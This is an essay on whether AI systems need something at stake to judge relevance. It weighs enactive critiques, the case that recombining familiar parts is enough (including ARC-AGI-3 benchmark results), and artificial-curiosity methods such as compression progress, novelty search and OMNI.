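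R3Con had nothing to lose, and its only goal was to answer the question. But the documents did not change while it read them, and a person had decided that the question was worth asking. These are novel instances in the sense used earlier, and even people who believe stakes are necessary expect borrowed relevance to mostly work on them. The result still counts against a broad version of the argument, that a system without wants never finds anything relevant. Jaeger and colleagues could call it mimicry, but if the mimicry finds the right document, the disagreement is about what to call the process, unless they can say where the mimicry will fail. They say that an algorithm will always miss something but give no example of a task at which one will fail.

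A goal that comes from someone else can likewise lead a system beyond what that person specified. Heylighen calls language models "allotelic", meaning that they can form goals only in service of a goal that someone else gave them. If the laboratory asks a model why the alloy gained weight, the model could form a goal that nobody gave it, such as finding out what differs between the tanks, and pursuing that goal could lead it to the window. The limit would matter more if the overall goal were in doubt, as it is when a situation calls for a new standard. The claim that a system needs something of its own to guide it is most plausible in that case, because there may be no settled instruction for the new goals to serve.

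### Whether a model with tools still lives in a small world

The claim that algorithms live in small worlds could mean two things. One is that a program's basic symbols and operations are fixed. This is true of any program, but it implies little about what the program can deal with. People have used the 26 letters of written English to describe viruses, black holes and other things that were unknown when the alphabet took shape. The human eye has only a few kinds of light-sensitive cell, yet physicists discovered X-rays by seeing a screen glow when it should have been dark.

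The claim may instead mean that someone has listed in advance every situation the program could meet. This is nearer to Savage's own usage, in which a small world is a decision whose possible states and outcomes the decision-maker has spelled out. The claim is true of a chess program, since the rules fix every legal position, and programs that find unknown moves in chess or Go are still in a small world in both senses. It was also roughly true of the early AI programs that Dennett and Dreyfus criticised. It is not obviously true of a language model that can search the web, run code and read instruments. When such a model runs an experiment, the result comes from the world, and the programmers may not have foreseen it, nor the training data contained it.

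Jaeger anticipates part of this, arguing that even when training is broad and indirect, people implicitly supply the frame by choosing the data and the objective. They do, but that frame may not confine the system. Training on the fixed objective of predicting text has produced models that can translate, write programs and discuss tax law, though nobody wrote those abilities into the objective. Jaeger and colleagues liken relevance realization to evolution by natural selection, in which a simple test, whether an organism leaves descendants, has led to eyes, wings and a huge variety of ways of living. They would answer that evolution keeps creating new possibilities, while a program moves among possibilities fixed at the start. That returns to the first meaning, under which the possibilities include every text anyone could write.

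A model with tools is still not in the same situation as an animal, because someone has to connect the tools. A model that receives only the weights of the alloy samples cannot discover that the heavy ones stood near the window, and neither could a brilliant chemist who had only those figures. A fair test of the argument would therefore let the system request other measurements or inspect the room. If it failed only when it could not gather more information, the cause would be its limited access to the world, not its lack of stakes.

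### Whether being impossible to formalise matters

Even if Jaeger and colleagues are right that no formal theory can define in general what is relevant, an algorithm might still be able to find relevant things. Nobody has produced a definition that covers every chair and nothing else, yet programs that learn from examples can recognise chairs in photographs, including chairs designed after the training ended. The comparison with fitness supports the same point, since natural selection finds traits that help animals survive without a complete list of them.

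The argument about screwdrivers has this weakness too. Someone opening a paint tin needs only one use of the screwdriver that works, and people cannot list every use either. To show that algorithms cannot exploit new affordances, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman would have to show that no algorithm can find a use that is new to it. This is a much stronger claim than that no algorithm can list every use. Language models will suggest dozens of odd uses for a screwdriver, but this is weak evidence that they can find new ones, because people have already written most of those uses down. A newly invented object with no documented uses would make a better test.

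The regress is a serious problem for a system that picks its rules by consulting further rules. According to the paper, organisms escape it because at some point they respond without first deciding what to consider. A trained neural network does this too. Heylighen describes how, at each step, a language model gives more weight to the earlier words that are most relevant to what comes next. Training has shaped this weighting, so the model does not have to search through all possible continuations, or through rules for choosing among them. In an unfamiliar case it may make an error by weighting the wrong things, but it does not get stuck in the regress.

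The parallels with mathematics are loose. Gödel's theorems concern what particular formal systems can prove, and they do not imply that a bacterium or a person can do something that a computer cannot. Rosen's claim is about organisms, but it is disputed. In *A Computable Expression of Closure to Efficient Causation* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart used a standard formal language for computation to express the kind of closed loop that Rosen described. They concluded that nothing in principle prevents a computer from modelling it, though they left open whether the loop captures everything essential to life.

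Even a sound proof of incompleteness would set only a weak limit. No simulation reproduces a storm in full, yet weather forecasts are good enough to plan a harvest by. Jaeger and colleagues themselves say that organisms need only a good enough action, not the best one. The proof would matter in practice only if what algorithms miss is what is needed when precedent runs out. That may be so, but the argument from formalisation does not show it.

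### A dilemma from within the enactive school

*The Blind Spot* (2024), by the astrophysicist Adam Frank, the physicist Marcelo Gleiser and the philosopher Evan Thompson, reaches a similar conclusion about AI, starting from human experience. It argues that scientists tend to forget that their abstractions start from lived experience, and then mistake the abstractions for the whole of reality, as when they treat the mind as a computer. In Big Think the month before the book came out, Frank argued that "hallucination" is the wrong word for a language model's false statements, because the model does not inhabit a world "in which there are mistakes to be made".

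Tom Froese, who heads a research unit on embodied cognition at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, comes from the same enactive tradition as Thompson but thinks the position has become hard to defend. In *Sense-Making Reconsidered*, forthcoming in *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*, Froese disputes the book's claim that no AI system comes close to realizing relevance. He argues that the claim drew much of its force from the failures of earlier AI, and that language models have now in practice overcome the problem of common-sense knowledge. The point about language models is a little generous, given the ones that recommended walking to the car wash, but it is broadly right for everyday questions.

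Enactive theorists have long said that competence with language requires "sense-making", the meaningful perspective that a living being has on its world. Froese argues that they must now accept either that language models are sense-makers without a living body or that competence with language does not require sense-making. The second option is a problem for Frank, Thompson and Gleiser, whose central claim is that human cognition is bound up with lived experience. That claim looks less secure if skill with language can exist without such experience. Froese chooses the first option and proposes that language models are a new, non-biological kind of sense-maker, with a form of embodiment that technology provides.

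This is a considerable change of mind. In *The Problem of Meaning in AI and Robotics* (2019), Froese agreed with the enactive view that things are meaningful to living beings because their existence is precarious, and he remained sceptical that deep neural networks solved the problem of meaning. He also co-wrote, with Durt and colleagues, the paper that compares a language model to something that moves a glove with no hand in it. If his new position is right, a system can have a meaningful perspective without anything to keep alive, which undermines the second step of the argument for stakes. But the case for his position so far rests on what the models can do, and someone who thinks a system can be competent without sense-making will not accept competence as proof.

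Other recent work suggests that the second option concedes less than Froese thinks. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* separates the context of a piece of text, meaning the human life in which people use it, from its "co-text", the words around it. Language models work only on co-text, but co-text makes up for the missing context remarkably well because its patterns come from people. On this account, the competence of language models still depends on sense-making by humans. Lemelin's transformative approach offers another response. If caring changes what human understanding is, a machine might match the results by other means without showing that caring is optional in people. Similarly, a pocket calculator adds correctly without any idea of quantity, but this doesn't show that a child's idea of quantity plays no part in how she adds.

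Heylighen accepts nearly every premise of the argument that only a system with something to lose can tell what matters, but he rejects its conclusion for most purposes. He agrees that values come from the struggle to stay alive, that language models have no such struggle and that they have "acquired preferences rather than inherent values". But he thinks these preferences let the models focus on what is relevant and so avoid the frame problem. He describes the preferences as complex enough for "most common situations that have been discussed by humans in text", which doesn't settle whether they are enough in situations that are uncommon or that people haven't written about.

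Froese's dilemma doesn't settle them either, because it starts from everyday competence with language, where human precedent is most plentiful. Someone who thinks only a system with something to lose can tell what matters can take the second option, credit the models' everyday success to the people who wrote the text, and predict that this success will fade as situations get further from anything people have written about. This claim is more modest than the one in *The Blind Spot* and, unlike the argument from formalisation, could turn out to be false. Its defenders must also explain why having something to lose would help in those situations, since the animal that eats the sweet, poisonous fruit has something to lose too.

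## The case that recombining familiar parts is enough

People who think recombination is enough doubt that any situation is very far from what people have written about. Suppose a fire breaks out in a greenhouse on Mars. Nobody has fought such a fire, but people have written plenty about fires, greenhouses and airtight rooms. Fire uses up oxygen, the crew need oxygen, and the plants produce it. So the fire threatens even people it never reaches, and losing the plants would matter for months. Once everyone has left the greenhouse, letting the air out would smother the fire. Someone who knew only the parts could work out most of what is relevant.

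The argument is that few situations are new in every part, and what people know about how much a part matters mostly carries over to new situations. General rules combine these judgments. For example, if a crew needs something and a fire uses it up, the fire endangers the crew. So a system that has learned these judgments and rules from human text can tell what matters in situations no human has seen. The system doesn't need to have anything at stake itself, because the people who wrote about fires already cared about avoiding harm from them.

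### How many wholes a few parts allow

A thousand concepts can form 499,500 pairs, 166,167,000 sets of three and more than eight trillion sets of five. Looking at one set every second, nonstop, would take over five years for the sets of three and about 260,000 years for the sets of five. Human precedent can therefore cover only a tiny fraction of the combinations, but it can easily cover all 1,000 parts. If judgments about the parts carry over to the combinations, a small stock of precedent can guide judgments about a very large number of them.

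Language already works by recombining familiar parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". The meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its words and how they fit together, a principle called compositionality. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that thought has the same structure. They doubted that neural networks could explain this structure unless the networks simply implemented a system that manipulates symbols by rules.

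But compositionality is a claim about meaning, and someone can understand a new sentence without knowing whether it matters. The argument therefore works only if importance combines in a similarly orderly way.

### New combinations in art and science

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, distinguished three kinds of creativity in *The Creative Mind* (1990) and later work. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as a poetic image does. Exploratory creativity finds unnoticed possibilities within an accepted style or set of rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas that were impossible before. One of Boden's examples is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring, made when chemists thought of such molecules as open chains.

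The benzene ring may not be a counterexample to the view that recombination is enough, since rings and molecules were both already familiar. Boden herself lists dropping or reversing a constraint among the ways to transform a set of rules, and anyone can learn to do that from earlier cases. Even the electron, which needed a new concept, can be described in old words as a very light particle with a negative charge, though physicists could give that description only after experiments had shown that something fitted it.

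The best-known statistical evidence comes from Brian Uzzi and colleagues, in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013). They examined 17.9 million scientific papers. For each pair of journals cited together in a paper, they compared how often the pair occurred across all papers with how often it would occur if the citations were shuffled at random. They used this comparison to measure how conventional each paper's typical pair was and how unusual its most unusual pairs were. Of the papers that were highly conventional overall but also contained some unusual pairs, about 9% were hits, meaning they were among the 5% most cited. The hit rate was only slightly above the 5% average for papers with just one of these features, and about 2% for papers with neither.

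This fits the idea that important science mostly consists of familiar material with a few unfamiliar connections. The evidence is indirect, though, because it uses two journals in a reference list to represent two ideas and citations to measure importance, and both are crude approximations. Even with the most successful mixture, about 91 in 100 papers were not hits.

### How well neural networks recombine

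Early tests supported Fodor and Pylyshyn's doubts. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "jump twice and walk" into sequences of actions. The language had 13 words, which could be combined into 20,910 commands. Networks trained on a random 80% of the commands got nearly all the rest right. But when the training included "jump" only on its own, alongside many commands like "walk twice", they got about 1% of the longer commands with "jump" right.

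By 2023 Lake and Baroni had largely overcome this failure, as they reported in *Nature*. They trained a network with no built-in symbolic rules on a long series of small invented languages, each of which required it to work out new words from a few examples. On a test with nonsense words it got 82.4% right, compared with 80.7% for 25 people. The network had learned to put new parts into familiar arrangements, but it still failed completely when it had to produce longer sequences than in training or handle certain new sentence structures.

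Language models can also follow rules that go against the patterns in their training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, invented languages that combined features rare or unknown in real ones, and described them to several models in ordinary English, without examples. For most of the rules, most models shifted their answers in the direction the description called for, and some translations matched the answer key exactly. The models, such as GPT-4o, were fairly old. Familiar patterns still influenced their answers, which is a concern for anyone relying on recombination when the usual answer is wrong.

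Scores on harder puzzles have since risen quickly. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark as targeting compositional complexity. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to infer the rules that turn one grid into the other. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24.03%. The 2026 winner scored 91.25%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Practice may explain part of this rise. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) notes that developers can have a model generate similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions, perhaps millions of times. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to the benchmark's colours without being told which number stood for which colour. For a model with that much practice, a new puzzle is a new example of a familiar kind.

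### Games in which the player must find out what counts

The Foundation designed its next benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, to make practice less useful. It consists of 135 small computer games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and can press a few keys, undo moves and, in some games, click on squares. Nobody explains what the keys do, which shapes matter or what counts as winning. A row of squares along the edge might be a timer, a clue or decoration. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win.

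The designers deliberately built the games from familiar parts, using only what psychologists call core knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes can be symmetrical or enclose one another, things fall and bounce, and some things pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". Each game opens with an easy level that shows the player how the game works, and later levels require several lessons at once, which the Foundation calls "difficulty through composition". To make sure the games differed, the Foundation checked whether one program could solve two games and still be less than half as long as two separate solutions. It also ran a program that pressed buttons at random for a million steps. That program was not supposed to solve any level after the first.

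Scores depend on efficiency. A model's score on each level is (h/a)², up to a cap, where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the model takes. A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

When the Foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones, and even there most attempts failed, with 145 successes in 342 (42%). All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of 14 solved another. A forum critic objects in *momom2's shortform* that people score 100% by definition, because the baseline comes from those who succeeded. That is a fair objection to the comparison with humans, but it doesn't affect the change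 in the models' scores over time.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.50%, and the Foundation wrote that even the latest reasoning models "show limited ability to cover novel domains". By July the best verified score was 7.78%, as Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The September scores below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December scores come from Faisal.

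| Reported | Model | Keeps only its own notes | Keeps its earlier reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, as TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) also reports. GPT-6 Astra had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them.

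The two columns differ in the harness, the software that shows a model the screen, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the near-perfect score to the harness, but the harness added only memory and gave no hints about the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. At least some of the early failures therefore happened because the model forgot what it had already found out, and they are weak evidence of whether it could recognise what was relevant.

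Harnesses can also contain a lot of human guidance. One that researchers had built around a few of the public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. The Foundation concluded that such strategies do not carry over to unseen games. It is harder to rule out that developers trained the autumn models on similar games, since the public examples had been available for months. But the private games share few mechanics with the public ones, which limits how much such training would help.

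These results are strong evidence that recombination is enough in one kind of novel domain. The Foundation had expected a player to choose its targets from "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues", but models with nothing at stake in the games found the targets anyway. They were told to win, and the game moved on to a new level when they succeeded. A designer had already fixed the hidden objective, so the games do not require a novel standard. The games also contain nothing like the electron, because the designers excluded parts that people would not recognise.

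### When importance lies in the interaction

Some things matter only in combination. In a study published in 1989, researchers testing whether alcohol affects felodipine, a drug for high blood pressure, used grapefruit juice to hide the taste of the alcohol. The volunteers had several times the expected amount of the drug in their blood, and the juice turned out to be the cause. Both the juice and the drug were ordinary, and nothing doctors then knew about the importance of either would have led them to worry about the two together.

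Let v(a) and v(b) be the importance of two parts alone, and let w(a,b) be what combining them adds. The importance of the whole is then v(a) + v(b) + w(a,b). If w is usually close to zero, one judgment for each of 1,000 parts is enough. If w is often large, a system needs up to 499,500 more judgments about pairs, even before considering sets of three, and human precedent won't contain most of them.

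A defender can reply that doctors were using the wrong parts. Grapefruit juice blocks an enzyme in the gut that breaks down felodipine. Anyone who knows this can predict trouble with other drugs the enzyme breaks down, even if nobody has yet taken them with grapefruit juice. Many apparent interactions become predictable once the parts are described in enough detail. But somebody first had to discover that the enzyme mattered, and in 1989 the existing record of juices and drugs did not show it. The reply works after that discovery, when the situation has become a novel instance.

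A better reply is that a system doesn't have to predict an interaction if it can test for it. ARC-AGI-3 offers some support. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff reviewed 160 replays by two models that scored below 0.5%. One common failure was that a model correctly saw what an action did but misunderstood the game as a whole. Zeng and colleagues address this with Schema, a harness that has a model decide which shapes are objects, write the game's rules as a program and check the program's predictions against what happens. With two Claude models, Schema scored about 99% on the public games.

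Here the system guesses from familiar parts and learns the missing values of w by playing the game. This is more than recombination, because a system that could only read about the games could not have corrected its guesses. The approach also depends on tests being easy and low-risk, as they are in a game, where a wrong move uses up one action. A wrong guess about a drug can kill someone, and no laboratory could test every food with every medicine.

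### Too many candidates

The huge number of possible combinations makes recombination attractive, but it also makes selection difficult. 1,000 concepts allow 166 million sets of three, almost all of them worthless, and a system that can produce any of them still has to decide which deserve attention. Boden thought that generating new ideas would be easier for AI than evaluating them. The results of Uzzi and colleagues also suggest that selection is difficult, since even the most promising mixture of familiar and unusual sources rarely produced a hit.

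*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes a system in which a language model proposes hypotheses about an ARC-AGI-3 game and states its predictions before acting, and ordinary code checks whether they come true. The system ran orderly experiments and discarded about three wrong theories in each run of 400 actions. But it completed no levels in 52 runs, because it never tested the right hypothesis.

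One answer is that a language model has learned which kinds of thing people usually connect and which kinds of explanation have worked, so most of the 166 million sets never come up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that also tests hypotheses about each game and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. The agent scored 75.56 on a public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, without training on the test games. The two systems differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but the contrast suggests that a better source of hypotheses can make the list short enough to test. But a list shaped by what people usually connect may leave out a connection nobody has made yet, such as the one between grapefruit juice and felodipine before it was discovered.

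Another answer is to rank candidates by a general standard that doesn't depend on the subject. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that searches for the shortest rule that accounts for a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a tiny fraction of a cent each. That is far below the best scores of 2026, but it shows that a preference for short rules can pick out some correct ones without any precedent for the particular puzzle.

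Such a preference helps once someone has decided what needs explaining. In the laboratory with the heavy alloy, a model could easily combine light, absorption and the position of the tanks into the right hypothesis, and it might even rank that hypothesis above other explanations for the extra weight. But it would first need a reason to pick the extra weight out of the laboratory's many odd readings, and no new level would appear to show that it had chosen well.

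## The case that artificial curiosity can stand in for stakes

A laboratory machine rewarded whenever it learned something would have a reason to investigate the heavy alloy, even with no score to show that it had chosen well. Researchers who work on artificial curiosity build rewards of this kind, hoping they can make some things more worth attending to than others, as defenders of stakes say hunger and danger do. The machine would need no human record of what matters in a new place and no life to lose. Unlike programs that learn by playing games against themselves, it also wouldn't need a winner and a loser.

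*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a three-year-old on a playground. A job and a house are too far off to guide her, but she easily finds things to do, and what she learns may be useful later. Someone who thinks relevance requires stakes will reply that the child is alive and that her curiosity evolved because it helped her ancestors survive. Whether curiosity also works in a system that doesn't need to survive depends heavily on how the designer measures novelty or learning.

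### Rewarding a shorter description of the past

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist, has worked on artificial curiosity since 1990. His proposal uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that bring a reward. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes a system that works in four steps:

1. It records everything it observes and does.
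2. A part of the system called the compressor looks for patterns that allow a shorter description of this record.
3. Whenever the compressor finds a shorter description, the system receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved.
4. The system learns to choose actions that lead to more such savings.

The reward is C(old compressor, h) − C(new compressor, h), where h is the record so far and C is the number of bits the compressor needs to describe it. Both compressors have to describe the same record, because otherwise the number of bits would rise simply because the record had grown, and hide what the system had learned.

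Suppose a robot watches three lamps for 1,000 seconds each and records every second whether the lamp is on. Each full record takes 1,000 bits. One lamp is always off, and the robot already has a 10-bit rule that describes this. Another flickers at random, so its record has no shorter description. The last lamp repeats a sequence of 20 signals. At first the robot stores all 1,000 signals, but once it notices the repetition, it needs only 20 bits for the sequence and perhaps 30 for the instruction to repeat it.

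| Lamp | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always off | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Repeating | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |

The repeating lamp is worth watching only at first. During the next 1,000 seconds, the robot's rule already covers what the lamp does, so the reward falls to almost nothing and the robot does better to look elsewhere. Schmidhuber says that a dark room and a screen of white noise are both boring because neither offers more to learn. A pattern also earns nothing if the compressor is too weak to find it. The digits of π, for example, look random to a simple statistical program, although a short program can generate all of them.

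Schmidhuber applies the idea to art, music and jokes as well as science. Newton's law of gravity takes only a few symbols to state, yet it shortens the description of a huge number of observations of falling objects. Einstein's theory then accounted for many of the remaining deviations. If important discoveries generally shorten descriptions in this way, a system could recognise one without any precedent for it, and so could plausibly choose which unexplained things to pursue in a novel domain.

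But the number of bits saved is a poor measure of importance when an important fact affects only a few observations. A rule about grapefruit juice and felodipine would hardly shorten a hospital's records, though it matters a lot to patients who take the drug. If the alloy laboratory's machine had a video camera, it would study how ripples cross the tanks rather than why a dozen samples gained weight, because learning the ripples might save millions of bits and explaining the weight gain might save a few hundred. The laboratory could remove the camera, but then a person would have decided what was worth recording.

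Schmidhuber presents curiosity as a supplement to a system's other goals, not as a complete set of goals. He notes that most systems have outside problems to solve, and recommends building in curiosity because outside rewards are often rare. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with those outside problems, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity does harm.

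### Rewarding surprise

Measuring compression progress takes a lot of computation, since the system has to keep testing its compressors on everything it has seen. Rewarding prediction errors takes less. A system predicts a new place badly and a familiar one well, so this reward draws it towards what it doesn't yet know. Schmidhuber's first systems, in 1990, worked this way, but he soon pointed out that they would be drawn to anything random. A robot rewarded for its errors could watch the flickering lamp forever, while one rewarded for compression progress would earn nothing from it.

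Pathak and colleagues describe the same trap with leaves moving in a breeze. Nobody can predict where each leaf will be, so a curious agent that tries to predict the whole image keeps being rewarded for watching them. They instead have the agent predict only what it can change or what can affect it. One neural network takes in the scenes before and after an action and predicts which action the agent took. The leaves don't help with this prediction, so training doesn't push the network to keep information about them. The network reduces each scene to a list of numbers, called features, that capture what does help. A second network predicts the next scene's features from the current features and the action. The reward is (η/2) × d², where d is the distance between the predicted and actual features and η is a number the designer sets.

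They tested this in a maze from the video game *Doom*, where the only outside reward was for reaching a particular spot, at least 270 steps from the start. The curious agent learned to reach it every time, while an agent without curiosity never did. When the researchers filled 40% of the curious agent's view with white noise, it still got a perfect score, while a version that predicted raw images did much worse. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no outside reward, the agent got through more than 30% of the first level. It stopped at a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to cross, because it never saw the far side and so its curiosity gave it no reason to keep trying.

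In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) ran agents with curiosity as their only reward in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. To isolate the effect of curiosity, they also hid the signal that a game had ended, since an agent rewarded for every moment it stays alive can score well in some games, such as *Breakout*. Death was therefore "just another transition" for their agents, but they tended to avoid it because it sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict. In 75% of the Atari games, one version scored higher than an agent acting at random.

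An agent with no stake in survival learned to stay alive because staying alive was more interesting than dying. This counts against the idea that self-preservation has to come first and curiosity can only serve it. But the result depends on what happens after death. If dying had opened a new part of the game, the agent would have learned to die under the same reward.

The agents also got a good deal of human help from the design of their environments. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity earned points because game designers lead players through a series of new challenges, so finding something new usually brings the player closer to winning. A salt-water tank isn't arranged this way, so the most surprising thing in it may not be the most useful. Even in some games, the curious agent did worse than random play.

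Burda and colleagues tested the problem of randomness directly by putting a television in a maze and giving the agent an action that switched it to a random channel. This "noisy TV" defeats the method of Pathak and colleagues because the agent's own action changes the picture, so the features have to include the picture. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents eventually learned to reach the goal. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) compares this to giving the agent a remote control, and says Schmidhuber proposed the first solution in 1991, which was to reward only errors that shrink over time. Pathak and colleagues wrote in 2017 that nobody had a practical way to measure such progress. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem and proposes another method that rewards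 learning progress.

Progress-based rewards solve this problem in principle, because no system can get better at predicting a random channel. They help a system distinguish what it can learn from what it can't, but they don't help it decide which of the things it can learn are worth learning.

### Searching for new behaviour

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley went further and removed the goal even from problems that have one. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they argue that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a system from reaching it. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when a person tries to pull her fingers out. To get free, she first has to push them further in, which looks like a step backwards.

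Their algorithm, novelty search, evolves small neural networks that each control a robot. It lets every network steer the robot for a fixed time and records what the robot did as a point in a space of behaviours. It then compares the point with those of the other current networks and with an archive of behaviours that were new when they first appeared. The novelty score is the average distance to the k nearest points:

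ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here x is the new behaviour and μ₁ to μₖ are its nearest neighbours. With k = 3, a behaviour at distances 1, 2 and 3 from its neighbours scores 2, and one at distances 10, 12 and 14 scores 12. The highest-scoring networks produce the next generation, with random changes, and behaviours that are new enough join the archive. A walking robot might first score well by falling over in different ways. Once it has used up the easy ways to fall, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

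Lehman and Stanley tested the method in mazes with dead ends close to the goal, and described each robot's behaviour by where it finished. For comparison, they ran the same evolutionary program with a reward for finishing near the goal, and again with networks selected at random. The table shows how many runs produced a robot that could reach the goal.

| Maze | Reward for novelty | Reward for closeness to goal | Random selection |
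|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the hard maze, rewarding robots for getting closer to the goal led them into dead ends and kept them there. Robots rewarded for novelty soon had to go elsewhere, because others had already finished in the same corners. This is good evidence that a system can find useful intermediate steps that nobody has identified, and that rewarding progress toward a goal can keep a system from reaching it.

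The open maze shows the main limit of the method. With the walls gone, a robot could always finish somewhere new by wandering further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. That space resembles what Jaeger and colleagues call a large world. Rewarding closeness to the goal did no better in the open maze, so the result isn't evidence that goals work better than novelty. Novelty seems to be a useful guide only where something else rules out most of the pointless ways to be different.

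The experimenters' choice of what counted as a difference also mattered. When they described behaviour only by the robot's distance from the goal, so that robots in different places could look identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs. Dividing the maze into 16 squares and ignoring differences within each square made the search about three times slower, but it still worked. Lehman and Stanley say that the measure must fit the problem. They also had to check whether each robot had reached the goal, because the novelty score could not identify the result they wanted.

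### Asking a language model what is interesting

A system that seeks learning progress or novelty can still spend its time on trivia. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) imagine an agent that keeps arranging silverware in slightly new ways, learning a little each time. They think every simple formula for interestingness will encourage this, and cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Lehman and his co-author Stanley, two of the leading advocates of searching for novelty, now agreed that a formula for it wasn't enough.

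OMNI uses a language model to help choose which tasks an agent trains on. It tracks how fast the agent is improving at each available task and mostly trains it on those where its success rate is changing. It also gives the language model a list of the tasks the agent already does well and asks which others people would find interesting to learn next. If the model labels a task boring, OMNI multiplies that task's selection weight by 0.001.

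The main test took place in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to *Minecraft*. The researchers chose 15 tasks as interesting, such as collecting wood or making a stone pickaxe, and added 90 boring ones, such as collecting a specific number of pieces of wood. They also included 1,023 impossible tasks as distractions. They removed enemies and the need for food, so the agent did not have to keep itself alive. A task counted as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time.

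| How the system chose tasks | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All possible tasks learned (of 105) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 | 4 |
| By learning progress | 9 | 55 |
| By learning progress and GPT-3's judgment | 14 | 82 |

Choosing tasks by learning progress, which requires no human opinion about which tasks matter, accounts for most of the improvement over random choice. Filtering tasks with GPT-3 accounts for the rest, and the agent did almost as well with this filter as with one the researchers had built to identify the interesting tasks correctly. But the boring tasks were mostly repetitions that nearly anyone would call boring, so recognising them meant applying a familiar standard to new instances.

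*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model is given tasks the agent has learned or failed and proposes a new one, such as crossing a bridge with moving segments. A language model then writes code for the simulated world and the reward. Next, a model compares the task with similar earlier ones and discards it if it isn't interestingly different. Otherwise, the agent trains on it, and the result goes into an archive used to generate later proposals. In principle, the system could create any task that a computer can simulate, though in these experiments it worked within a single physics simulator.

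OMNI-EPIC chooses its own problems and writes its own measure of success for each one, which no game-playing program does. But both versions of OMNI deliberately combine curiosity with a sense of relevance borrowed from people, so their success cannot show that curiosity can replace human judgment. If people's sense of what is interesting fails in some new field, OMNI will probably steer the agent away from the tasks that would reveal the failure.

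### Learning a measure of interestingness

Another approach is to let a program discover what makes something interesting. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (Tsoukalas, Saha and colleagues, 2025) describes an environment in which programs develop mathematical theories by introducing definitions and by stating and proving theorems. Most of the objects a program could define are worthless, and earlier systems used handwritten measures of interestingness to choose among them. The new method, EvoAbstract, has a language model write and improve such measures. The resulting measures were significantly better than the handwritten ones at guiding programs to discover concepts in elementary number theory and finite fields.

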